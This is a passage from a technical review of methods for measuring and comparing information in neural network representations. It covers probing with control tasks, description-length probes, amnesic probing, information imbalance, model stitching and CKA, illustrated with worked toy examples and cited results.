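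In layout A, the weights cancel as they did in the XOR argument, so the two scores for ab = +1 add up to 2c, and so do the two for ab = −1. The four margins therefore add up to 2c − 2c = 0 for any weights. Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss cannot be lower than the loss at the average margin of 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The reader achieves this minimum by giving both answers a probability of one half, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

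In layout B, the second coordinate is ab. With w₁ = 0, w₂ = k and c = 0, every margin equals k. The loss is 0.45 bits at k = 1 and 0.01 bits at k = 5, and it approaches 0 as k grows. The definition of usable information takes this limit, so its value is exactly 1 bit.

| Target | Total information, either layout | Usable by a logistic reader, layout A | Usable by a logistic reader, layout B |
|---|---|---|---|
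| a | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| ab | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A layer that turned layout A into layout B would raise the usable information about ab from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues describe such a rise as a violation of the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says that it isn't one, because the layer only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because the inequality is guaranteed for mutual information but not for the information a limited reader can use.

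The result depends on the choice of V, and no choice is neutral. With a linear reader whose weights can be any size, the identity, stretched and sheared networks described earlier would score the same. Limiting the size of the weights would give the stretched network a different score from the identity network. Usable information is easier to estimate when V is a simple family. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of examples. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses the same quantity to analyse stitching and common similarity metrics.

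### Probing in practice

Probing is the usual way to measure how much information a limited model can extract from a representation. A researcher records a frozen network's vectors for a set of labelled inputs, trains a probe to predict the labels from some of the vectors, and tests it on the rest. Subtracting the test loss from the entropy of the labels gives an estimate of usable information, though most studies report accuracy instead.

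*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes linear probing as one of the simplest and most widely used ways to find concepts inside language models. Sparse autoencoders are a more elaborate tool that re-expresses a layer's activations as a large set of features, with only a few active at a time. Evaluations cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) found that they do not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks.

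Researchers identified the main weaknesses of probing, and developed most of the remedies, between 2019 and 2021. They mostly used ELMo and BERT, language models from the late 2010s. The scores below for those two models are now only of historical interest, but the methods are still in use.

### When the probe does the work

A powerful probe can be accurate even if the representation contributes little. If each word's vector only identifies the word, a large probe could still reach high accuracy by memorising each word's usual part of speech, such as noun for "dog". That accuracy would not show that the language model had encoded parts of speech.

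Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task to test how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb everywhere it appeared. The language model could not have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

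On ELMo's first layer, a probe with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. The larger probe was much better at memorising the random tags but barely better at predicting the real ones. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its accuracy on the real tags (97.2%) and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way to limit probe complexity at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

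Selectivity depends on how easily a probe can identify the words, as well as on how well the representation encodes the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore somewhat overstates the case when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer. A layer that encoded both word identity and part of speech perfectly would have poor selectivity.

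Some researchers instead favor stronger probes. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains in its summary of the debate that if probing is a way to estimate mutual information, a more expressive predictor can improve the estimate. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure total information. But a perfect probe would never score a language model's vectors above the original sentence, so it couldn't show what the model had made easier to read.

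Recent work has adapted control tasks to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. Each probe predicted whether a state would work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The score was the probability that a probe ranked a randomly chosen successful state above a failed one. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B. Position alone cannot explain these margins, but the probes may have relied on another shortcut.

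### The effort behind an accuracy score

Two probes can reach the same accuracy when one has found a simple rule and the other has memorised thousands of cases. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this difference by treating probing as a problem of sending data. Alice has the representations and their labels, and Bob has only the representations. The score is the number of bits that Alice needs to send Bob all the labels. If they already shared a trained probe p, the cost would be

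−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|zᵢ)

which is the probe's log loss added up over the data. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also cover the cost of conveying it.

Voita and Titov calculated that cost in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, and weights that don't need much precision cost less. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next one. After each block, they retrain on everything sent so far:

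L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ (probability that the current probe gives the next block)

For example, suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally common values. The first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the probe has learned the rule by then and gives every later label a probability of 0.99, the other 900 take about 13 bits, so the total is about 113. If another probe ends up equally accurate but needs 500 labels to learn the rule, and gives both values equal probability until then, the total is about 507 bits.

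In ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context, accuracy was higher on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code was shorter for the real tags (163 kilobits) than for the random ones (267 kilobits). Across ten probe set-ups, the real task was always the more regular one by description length, but accuracy gave the wrong result in eight. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the probe's random starting weights, whereas layer 1 always ranked higher by description length.

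This approach is still in use. For example, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) includes a description-length probe.

However, description length depends on how much labelled data the researcher has. Whitney and colleagues showed this by plotting a probe's loss against the number of training examples. Description length is the area under that curve up to the size of the dataset, so a representation that gives quick but mediocre results can score better than another on a small dataset but worse on a large one. They proposed instead to choose a target loss ε in advance and count the examples a probe needs to reach it, a measure called ε sample complexity. In the table, description lengths are in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, and the task is again to predict parts of speech.

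| ELMo layer | Description length with 461 examples | Description length with 474,838 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | More than 474,838 |
| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 had the shortest description length with 461 examples but was clearly the worst layer with the full dataset. No layer was close to the target loss with 461 examples, so the sample-complexity measure would have shown only that this was too few examples for any of them.

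Whitney and colleagues also proposed a related measure, surplus description length, which adds up the loss above ε as the training set grows. A representation scores somewhat better on this measure if the probe's loss gets close to ε early. Both measures still depend on the type of probe and the choice of ε. The best measure depends on the user's situation. Whitney and colleagues say that accuracy on a fixed dataset may be a reasonable choice for someone who will never have more data, and mutual information may suit someone with unlimited free data.

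### Information the network does not use

None of these corrections shows whether the network uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on the resulting network could still tell past from present tense with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a probe on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, when networks started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy on tense was only about 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

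A direct test is to remove the information and see whether the network gets worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this by training a linear probe, deleting the directions it relied on, and repeating this on what remained until no linear probe beat guessing. It then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, it deleted the same number of random directions.

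A linear probe identified the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from always giving the most common answer. Yet removing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 89.65%. BERT's last step therefore seems to use parts of speech but not phrase starts, though earlier layers may have used phrase starts.

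Other results are less clear. To erase the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but it also fell to 12% when they deleted 738 random directions, so most of the drop may have had nothing to do with grammar. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes two methods that remove the target information more precisely.

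Many researchers delete only the single direction the probe found, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) showed that this shortcut doesn't show whether the network needs the information. Suppose a representation stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the network also reads the first copy, its performance collapses, although y is still in the representation. If it reads the second, its performance doesn't change, although it depends on y entirely.

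Jiang found that, in trained networks, a refitted probe recovered its original accuracy in every case checked. Full linear erasure, by contrast, reduced the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while deleting random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Even full erasure removes only information that a linear probe can find, so a network could still use a nonlinear copy.

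Jiang's results complicate the interpretation of *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026). Sharma and colleagues trained small transformers to close nested brackets of several types, such as ([{}]). Probes could read the nesting depth, but deleting the directions they found had almost no effect. Stopping a closing bracket from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random connection. By Jiang's standard, the near-zero effect of the deletion is evidence that the network doesn't need depth only if a probe refitted after the deletion also fails to find it. Other interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism uses the depth directions to locate the matching bracket. Jiang's bracket networks had to output the depth, so it is less surprising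 that they depended on it.

Other recent studies of language models also find that information a probe can read may have little effect on behaviour. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used a linear method to recover relations between a concept and its parent category in four language models, with accuracy of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but changing the directions the method found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features most aligned with a truthfulness probe were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's behaviour.

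A failed probe doesn't show that a layer is irrelevant to the task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for image patches containing objects affected the final count, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count easily, but the vectors for those patches no longer affected the answer. A plausible explanation is that the middle layers hold local evidence that attention has not yet combined into a total.

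### Do neighbours stay neighbours?

Probes need labels and a chosen property. Information imbalance, which Glielmo and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares two representations directly, without either. It asks whether inputs that are close together in space A are also close together in space B. For each input, find its nearest neighbour in A. Then rank all the other inputs by their distance from it in B, starting at 0 for the closest, and note the neighbour's rank. With N inputs, the information imbalance is

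Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of the nearest neighbour in A)

A value near 0 means that neighbours in A are also neighbours in B, and a value near 1 means that closeness in A does not help predict closeness in B. Δ(A → B) and Δ(B → A) can differ. Suppose A contains the temperature and humidity of many days, and B only the temperature. Days that are close in A have similar temperatures, so Δ(A → B) is low. Days with the same temperature may differ greatly in humidity, so Δ(B → A) is higher. Comparing the two values would correctly identify A as the more informative space.

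Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, used the measure to study how wrong labels affect hidden layers. They trained networks of many sizes on the MNIST digits and on small photographs (CIFAR-10), after replacing some of the training labels with random ones. In small networks, noisy labels produced slightly more informative hidden layers than clean labels did. In larger networks, clean labels produced the more informative layers, but the difference almost disappeared when the networks were very large. Label noise mainly damaged the last layer before the output.

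Training on entirely random labels had a worse effect. In large networks, it made the hidden layers less informative than those of an untrained network with random weights, and a classifier trained on them was less accurate on the real task. This supports Umar and colleagues' suggestion that information imbalance can be used to compare the quality of representations without labels. However, the evidence comes from two simple kinds of network and two small datasets. The measure also doesn't account for which information a task needs, so it may rate a space as more informative because it preserves irrelevant detail.

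Despite its name, information imbalance depends on how a representation is arranged, because it uses only the order of distances between points. Rotating a space or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the result, but stretching it along one direction can. Suppose A has two independent coordinates of equal spread, and B is a copy of A with the second coordinate divided by 1,000. Each space can be recovered exactly from the other, so their total information is equal. But a point's nearest neighbour in B depends almost entirely on the first coordinate, so it may be far away in A. The measure would rate A as more informative than B. Umar and colleagues relate information imbalance to an information-theoretic quantity, but that quantity describes the distances between points, so it changes when the distances change.

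### Representations that are probability distributions

Some networks represent each input as a probability distribution instead of a single vector. A variational autoencoder, for example, usually represents an image as a Gaussian distribution and passes a random sample from it to later layers. If the distributions for two images overlap heavily, those layers cannot reliably tell the images apart. A measure that compares only the means of the distributions would not detect this overlap.

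Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024), in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces*, started from two existing measures for comparing ways of sorting data into groups. If U and V are the groups that two methods assign to the same input, the normalised mutual information and the variation of information are

NMI(U, V) = I(U; V) / √(H(U) H(V))

VI(U, V) = H(U) + H(V) − 2 I(U; V)

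Identical groupings have an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0. So do layouts A and B when each of their four points is treated as its own group, because each layout determines the other. Comparing the grouping by a alone with the grouping by ab alone gives an NMI of 0 and a VI of 2 bits. Neither measure reflects how easily a reader could get from one grouping to the other.

When each input is represented by a probability cloud, U is a random point from that cloud, and part of its entropy is noise unrelated to the input. Two identical representations would then no longer have an NMI of 1. Murphy and colleagues solved this by replacing H(U) with I(U; U′), where U and U′ are two independent draws from the same input's cloud. The two draws share only information about the input, so I(U; U′) excludes the noise. They made the same change for V. Identical representations again have an NMI of 1 and a VI of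 0, though the new VI is no longer always a true distance.

To estimate these quantities quickly, Murphy and colleagues calculate how much each pair of clouds overlaps. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap at all. For N sampled inputs, the information that the representation conveys about its input X is at least

−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ ((1/N) Σⱼ BCᵢⱼ)

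If the clouds form two equal groups, with complete overlap within each group and none between them, the formula gives 1 bit. It gives at most log₂ N bits, so it works best for representations that convey only a few bits. Murphy and colleagues applied their measures to collections of generative models and found that separately trained models often captured the same pieces of information in individual dimensions. The models' full representations also had consistent information content, despite variation during training.

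These measures depend on distance through the overlap between clouds. For two round, bell-shaped clouds with the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart, BC = e^(−d²/8σ²). This is 0.88 when d equals σ and 0.01 when d is six times σ, so the overlap depends on distance relative to the noise. Stretching the centres and the noise together leaves the overlap unchanged, which makes these measures less sensitive to arrangement than information imbalance. But if the noise stays fixed, moving the centres closer together destroys information. An ordinary network has no noise, so a researcher has to add some to use these measures, and the amount added determines which differences between inputs count.

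## Testing whether one representation can stand in for another

To measure the usable information in a representation, a researcher has to choose a model that takes it as input. In stitching, that model is the later layers of a second trained network. The researcher replaces one of that network's representations with a representation from another network, then checks whether the remaining layers still perform their task. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015, and researchers now use it widely to measure functional similarity.

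### How stitching works

The network that supplies the representation is the sender, and the one that reads it is the receiver.

1. Cut both networks at a chosen layer. Keep the front of the sender and the back of the receiver, and freeze their weights.
2. Join the two parts with a connector, a small layer that converts the sender's vectors into vectors the receiver can process.
3. Train only the connector, usually on the correct labels for the task.
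4. Divide the stitched network's test accuracy by the receiver's original accuracy.

If the receiver scores 90% by itself and the stitched network scores 81%, the ratio is 0.9.

The connector has to be weak, because a powerful one could solve the task largely on its own. Most researchers use an affine map, which computes weighted sums and adds constants. Image networks often hold a separate vector for each position in the image, and the connector then applies the same affine map at every position. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) checked that their connectors were weak enough by joining trained networks to untrained ones with random weights. Accuracy was mostly low, as expected with weak connectors.

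### What the extra loss measures

Almudévar and Ortega showed how stitching relates to usable information. Let Z₁ be the sender's representation, Z₂ the receiver's, and Y the correct answer. Usable conditional information is the amount by which Z₂ reduces the loss of a reader that already has Z₁:

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = H_V(Y|Z₁) − H_V(Y|Z₁, Z₂)

The family V here contains only the receiver's frozen back, reading Z₂ directly, and the same frozen back reading Z₁ through any allowed connector. For this family, Almudévar and Ortega proved that

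I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, stitched loss with the best connector − receiver's own loss)

If the best stitched network has a loss of 0.5 bits and the receiver has a loss of 0.3 bits, then the receiver's later layers can extract 0.2 bits more from Z₂ than from Z₁.

The result follows almost directly from the choice of V. No predictor in this family can combine Z₁ and Z₂, so a reader that has both can only use whichever gives the lower loss. The extra loss can therefore be zero even when combining the representations would help. Suppose two networks answer a yes-or-no question, each representation is a single sign that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each sign gives a loss of 0.47 bits, so the extra loss is zero in both directions. Yet the signs disagree on 18% of inputs, and a reader that could combine them would have a loss of only 0.26 bits.

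Almudévar and Ortega also state that, for connectors of unlimited power, perfect stitching in both directions means the two representations contain identical information about the task. The two signs are a counterexample, because equal losses don't imply equal information. This counterexample doesn't affect the result for the restricted family of connectors.

### Why one direction is not enough

A layer's input can stand in for its output if the connector can do what the layer does. The reverse may be impossible, because the layer may have discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions and use the lower of the two ratios as the similarity score.

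They tested this on 58 trained image classifiers, covering 14 architectures and six datasets, which gave 12,459 pairs of layers. They compared networks only within the same dataset and broad type, so they did not compare convolutional networks with plain fully connected ones, and they did not include transformers. The difference between the two stitching directions was most often near zero, probably because many pairs were neighbouring layers, but it was large for a substantial number of pairs. A researcher who stitched those pairs in only one direction could have called them similar or dissimilar depending on which network was the sender.

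A limited connector can also cause the asymmetry, which Almudévar and Ortega attribute to lost information. For example, two networks must output b, where a and b are each 1 or −1. One uses layout A, (a, b), and reads its second coordinate. The other uses layout B, (a, ab), and multiplies its two coordinates. When layout A is the sender, an affine connector can turn every (a, b) into (1, b), and the receiver multiplies 1 by b to get the right answer every time. When layout B is the sender, the connector has to produce b as a weighted sum of a and ab. This is the XOR problem, and the connector can get at most three of the four inputs right. The ratio is therefore 1 in one direction and 0.75 in the other, although both layouts hold the same two bits.

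### Connectors that succeed in the wrong way

The successful connector in this example doesn't reproduce the receiver's representation. When a = −1 and b = +1, the receiver would normally compute (−1, −1), but the connector gives it (1, 1), the vector the receiver computes for a different input. The answer is still right because both vectors lead to the same output.

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that something like this was happening in real networks. They stitched every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers, at every block of layers. A late layer of the sender worked well in place of almost any earlier layer of the receiver, even a distant one. This could be because the connector only had to pass on the image's class, which late layers still contain, or because it was "hacking" the receiver with unrealistic features that happened to produce the right label. They measured the distance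 between the vectors the connector supplied and those the receiver normally uses, but the results didn't show which explanation was correct.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, provided stronger evidence for hacking. They cut a network, stitched it to itself, and tested which of its layers could best stand in for a given layer, which should be the layer itself. They trained connectors either on the task's labels (task loss matching) or to reproduce the receiver's own vectors (direct matching). Direct matching can be scored by the accuracy of the stitched network or by the remaining distance between the vectors. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer in ten convolutional networks (ResNet-18) and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti).

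| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to another layer than to itself. Training the connectors caused this, because they all started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the test. The test is somewhat harsh, since many pairs of layers scored close to the maximum and a tiny difference in accuracy could determine which scored highest. But the high scores for distant layers are part of the problem.

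Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. When the connector was trained by task loss matching, the detector could usually tell its output from normal activations, often perfectly. This was true even for some layers stitched to themselves, where the connector could have left the activations unchanged. A high stitching score may therefore show only that the receiver gives the right answers on activations it would never normally get.

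### Stitching colour, birdsong and noise

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested whether successful stitching means that two networks use the same information. They made versions of the MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. One network learned to classify the digit while the colour varied at random, and another learned to classify the colour while the digit varied. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

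The colour network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour, with no digits in them, and stitched it into a network trained on grey digits. They used only the colour patches to train and test the connector. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task.

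They also repeated the test without a sender. They drew a random vector for each of ten classes, added noise to make 6,000 examples per class, and fed these through a connector into the digit network. This worked as well as a trained sender. In a similar experiment with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the noise scored below 5% at the first two blocks but 96.59% at the third and 100% at every later point. The network's own accuracy was 76.13%.

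Clustering explains these results. If a sender puts the examples of each class close together, the connector only has to move ten cluster centres. In a space with at least nine dimensions, an affine map can send ten centres in general position to any ten points, including points that the receiver assigns to the ten desired labels, whatever the clusters originally meant. Stitching accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues increased the noise around each centre so that the clusters began to overlap. They also stitched digit networks to themselves and successfully trained the connector to shift every label by one, so that a 7 became an 8. This worked especially well in later layers.

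Some of these cases are less surprising than they sound. Smith and colleagues stitched an ImageNet network into one trained to recognise birds from spectrograms of their songs, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The stitched network was more accurate than the birdsong network (88.40% against 77.98%) only when they joined the two just before the final classifier. At that point, only a linear readout remained of the birdsong network. The connector and readout together form a single linear readout, so the test showed little more than that a linear probe can classify photographs from ImageNet features.

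Several of the experiments also depart from the usual procedure by training the connector on a task the receiver never learned. The first colour experiment does not do this, and its stitching score is arguably correct, because colour can stand in for shape as long as every digit has its own colour. But the score does not show that the two networks hold the same information, since the substitution would fail once colour and digit varied independently.

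Stitching also gives contradictory results about which representation is better. Some researchers have argued that if a stitched network outperforms the receiver, the sender's representation must be better. By that standard, the colour network's representation was better than the digit network's. But when Smith and colleagues swapped the sender and receiver, the stitched network again outperformed the receiver at some layers, which would make the digit network's representation better. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy. The connector was evidently improving the representation, so its contribution can't be separated from the sender's.

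*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) shows that stitching can also overstate similarity because a connector can use directions in the sender's representation that don't affect the sender's own behaviour. In small recurrent networks trained to count objects, connectors that passed on only two dimensions worked almost perfectly. Grant's alternative rotates both networks' representations, swaps only a selected part of one vector for the matching part of another, and requires the swaps to work within each network and in both directions between them. Meeting these requirements took about four dimensions. The stricter test also gave a low score when Grant compared a recurrent network with a transformer that recomputes the count at every step, although their hidden states were fairly similar by two common geometric measures. A swap may still include some irrelevant activity, and most of the evidence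 comes from simple counting tasks.

### Direct matching and its cost

Direct matching trains the connector to output a vector as close as possible to the one the receiver would have computed for the same input. It needs no labels, and least squares gives the best affine connector. In the example with layouts A and B, the closest an affine map can get to (a, ab) from (a, b) is (a, 0), because ab is uncorrelated with both a and b. The receiver then multiplies a by 0 and gets 0 for every input, so it cannot determine the answer. Direct matching therefore detects the difference between the layouts, which task loss matching did not.

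Balogh and Jelasity found that when direct matching gave high similarity, the connector's output also looked like normal activations. But how closely the activations match is a poor guide to how well the receiver will work. The stretched network described earlier has hidden vectors (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) for its two inputs. If a connector produced (10, 0) and (0, 0), its squared error would be only 0.01, out of a total squared length of 100.01, yet the receiver could no longer respond to the second input. Conversely, a large error in a direction that doesn't affect the receiver's output would do no harm.

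*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports this problem in large vision models, where a small discrepancy at the join did not guarantee similar final features. Training the connector to match the receiver's final features gave better results than matching at the join. One stitched pair, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, could outperform both of its parent networks when tested with a linear probe. Such gains are useful for building a better model, but they make the score harder to interpret as a measure of similarity.

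### Functional latent alignment and its cost

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes a compromise called functional latent alignment. It trains the connector to match the receiver's vectors at the join and at every later layer before the output. The loss is a weighted average of the errors at these layers, each divided by the size of its target vector. A mistake that grows as it passes through the receiver therefore adds more to the loss than one that shrinks.

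Functional latent alignment requires running the receiver's later layers throughout training and choosing how much weight to give each layer. It also doesn't solve the problem of different cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on photographs in which a coloured pixel gave away the class. The sender did barely better than chance on ordinary photographs, yet its deep layers appeared highly similar to those of a normally trained network, whether they trained the connector with functional latent alignment, by direct matching or on outputs. Connectors trained in any of these ways could also exploit coloured pixels that neither network had seen in its own training.

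Their further remedy is to test whether the receiver ignores the same differences between inputs as the sender. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender gives it almost the same vector as the image. They then train the connector to reproduce the receiver's response to the adjusted noise, and test the stitched network on ordinary images. If the receiver also responds to the noise as it does to the image, the connector learns the right mapping; otherwise it learns one that fails on ordinary images. This method doesn't help when the connector is trained on labels, because the labels don't depend on how the receiver responds.

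With this change, the similarity between the coloured-pixel network and the normal one quickly fell to chance, and the connectors made much less use of unfamiliar cues. The change requires a separate optimisation for every training image. It also makes the scores depend on how the receiver responds to synthetic images it would not normally receive, so two networks that behave alike on every photograph could still get a low score. Athanasiadis and colleagues compared direct matching, functional latent alignment and matching the receiver's outputs, and found that none was clearly best. Methods that found more similarity tended to rely more on unfamiliar cues. The researchers had no independent standard for similarity, so they had to judge the methods by whether the results agreed with reasonable expectations.

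Low scores are also hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider task loss matching suitable for showing that two representations are not functionally similar, because a low score means the connector failed even though it was free to produce abnormal activations. Smith and colleagues point out that training may have failed to find a good connector. A low score is therefore stronger evidence of dissimilarity if it persists with longer training and different settings.

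### Would more tasks solve the problem?

Someone who thinks only function matters has a good reply to these failures. Colour and shape look interchangeable only because the test used one task and images in which the two always went together. If the stitched network has to report the thickness of a pen stroke, the colour patches and random noise will fail. If two representations can stand in for each other on every task, it is hard to see how any remaining difference between them could matter.

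Almudévar and Ortega give this reply some support. They proved that, under certain conditions, functional similarity on a detailed task implies functional similarity on any coarser task made by merging its answers. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones. They left the networks trained on the fine classes unchanged, trained a new linear readout for the coarse classes, and repeated the stitching. Similarity was at least as high on the coarse task as on the fine one, apart from rare exceptions near the top of the scale, which they attribute to noise in training. If the connector causes maples to be mistaken for oaks, accuracy falls on the fine task but not on the coarse one, where both are trees. Similarity on the coarse task is therefore weak evidence of similarity on the fine one.

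Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task, since any answer that depends only on the input can be computed from it. But what this test measures depends on the model used to reconstruct the input from the representation.

There are 16 possible yes-or-no questions about the two signs in layouts A and B, because each of the four inputs can have either answer. A reader of unlimited power can answer all 16 from either layout, so adding tasks will never reveal that the layouts differ. The same is true of any reversible scrambling, which is why *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) rejects mutual information for comparing representations. If the reader is unlimited and every task is included, functional similarity tests only information content.

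Arrangement matters again when the reader is limited. A linear reader can answer only 14 of the 16 questions from either layout, and which 14 depends on the layout. With layout A it fails on whether ab is +1 and whether ab is −1, and with layout B it fails on whether b is +1 and whether b is −1.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out what happens when one averages over all tasks. Let X be a representation's matrix for M inputs, with columns that average zero, and let t be a list of target values for those inputs. A linear reader chooses weights w that make its output Xw line up with t, but pays a penalty of strength β for large weights. Its best output is

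Xw = XXᵀt / (Mβ)

The reader's output depends on the representation only through XXᵀ, the similarity matrix of inner products. Harvey and colleagues compared the outputs of two such readers, one for each representation, and averaged their agreement over random targets that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. After rescaling, this average equals linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score for how closely two similarity matrices match. So for this reader and this mix of tasks, CKA measures both how similarly the representations are arranged and how closely the readers' outputs agree.

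The score for layouts A and B is 0.5. A reader of layout A can recover the parts of a target that depend linearly on a and b, while a reader of layout B can recover the parts that depend on a and ab. The layouts match completely on a and have nothing else in common. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show this pattern, and someone who cares only about a would be wrong to treat 0.5 as partial agreement.

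The kind of limit on the reader also affects the similarity. Suppose a copy of layout A shrinks b to a tenth of its size, giving (a, b/10), so reading b takes weights ten times as large. If the reader is penalized for large weights, the similarity between the copy and the original is 0.71. If it is penalized only for large outputs, the similarity is 1, because larger weights can undo the shrinking without adding to the penalty.

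The functional view therefore still holds, but even with a wider set of tasks, someone has to decide what the reader can compute and how much each task counts. Random targets give tasks that nobody would care about the same weight as any others, and an unlimited reader can compute things that no actual layer can.

### Does similar representation imply similar function?

Almudévar and Ortega proved that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Braun and colleagues found that networks can have the same representation but different functions. Both results are correct, and they don't conflict because they make different assumptions about the readout.

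Suppose two networks both have layout A as their hidden layer, but one outputs a and the other outputs b. Their representations are identical, yet their outputs agree on only half of the inputs. Braun and colleagues keep each network's own readout and define its function as the mapping from input to output, so these two networks have different functions. In their two-layer linear networks, the first weight matrix determines the representation, and the second can change without affecting it. A network can also learn something new by changing only its later layers, and a researcher who examined only the earlier layers would miss it.

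Almudévar and Ortega ask whether the two representations could support the same predictions, given suitable readouts. Their definition explicitly doesn't require the existing readouts to agree. A new readout trained to report a, b or ab would do equally well on either network's hidden layer, so by this definition the two layers are functionally similar for every task. Stitching also counts them as similar even though the original networks disagree half the time, because the identity map is a perfect connector in both directions on either network's task.

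Almudévar and Ortega's theorem also requires each representation to be exactly recoverable from the other by a reader in the chosen family. In their experiments, the probability that a stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy approached 1 as recovery became nearly perfect. The theorem doesn't cover approximate recovery, and the stretched network shows that a tiny error can matter a great deal. For approximately similar representations, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds a stitched network's error in terms of how well the two similarity matrices align.

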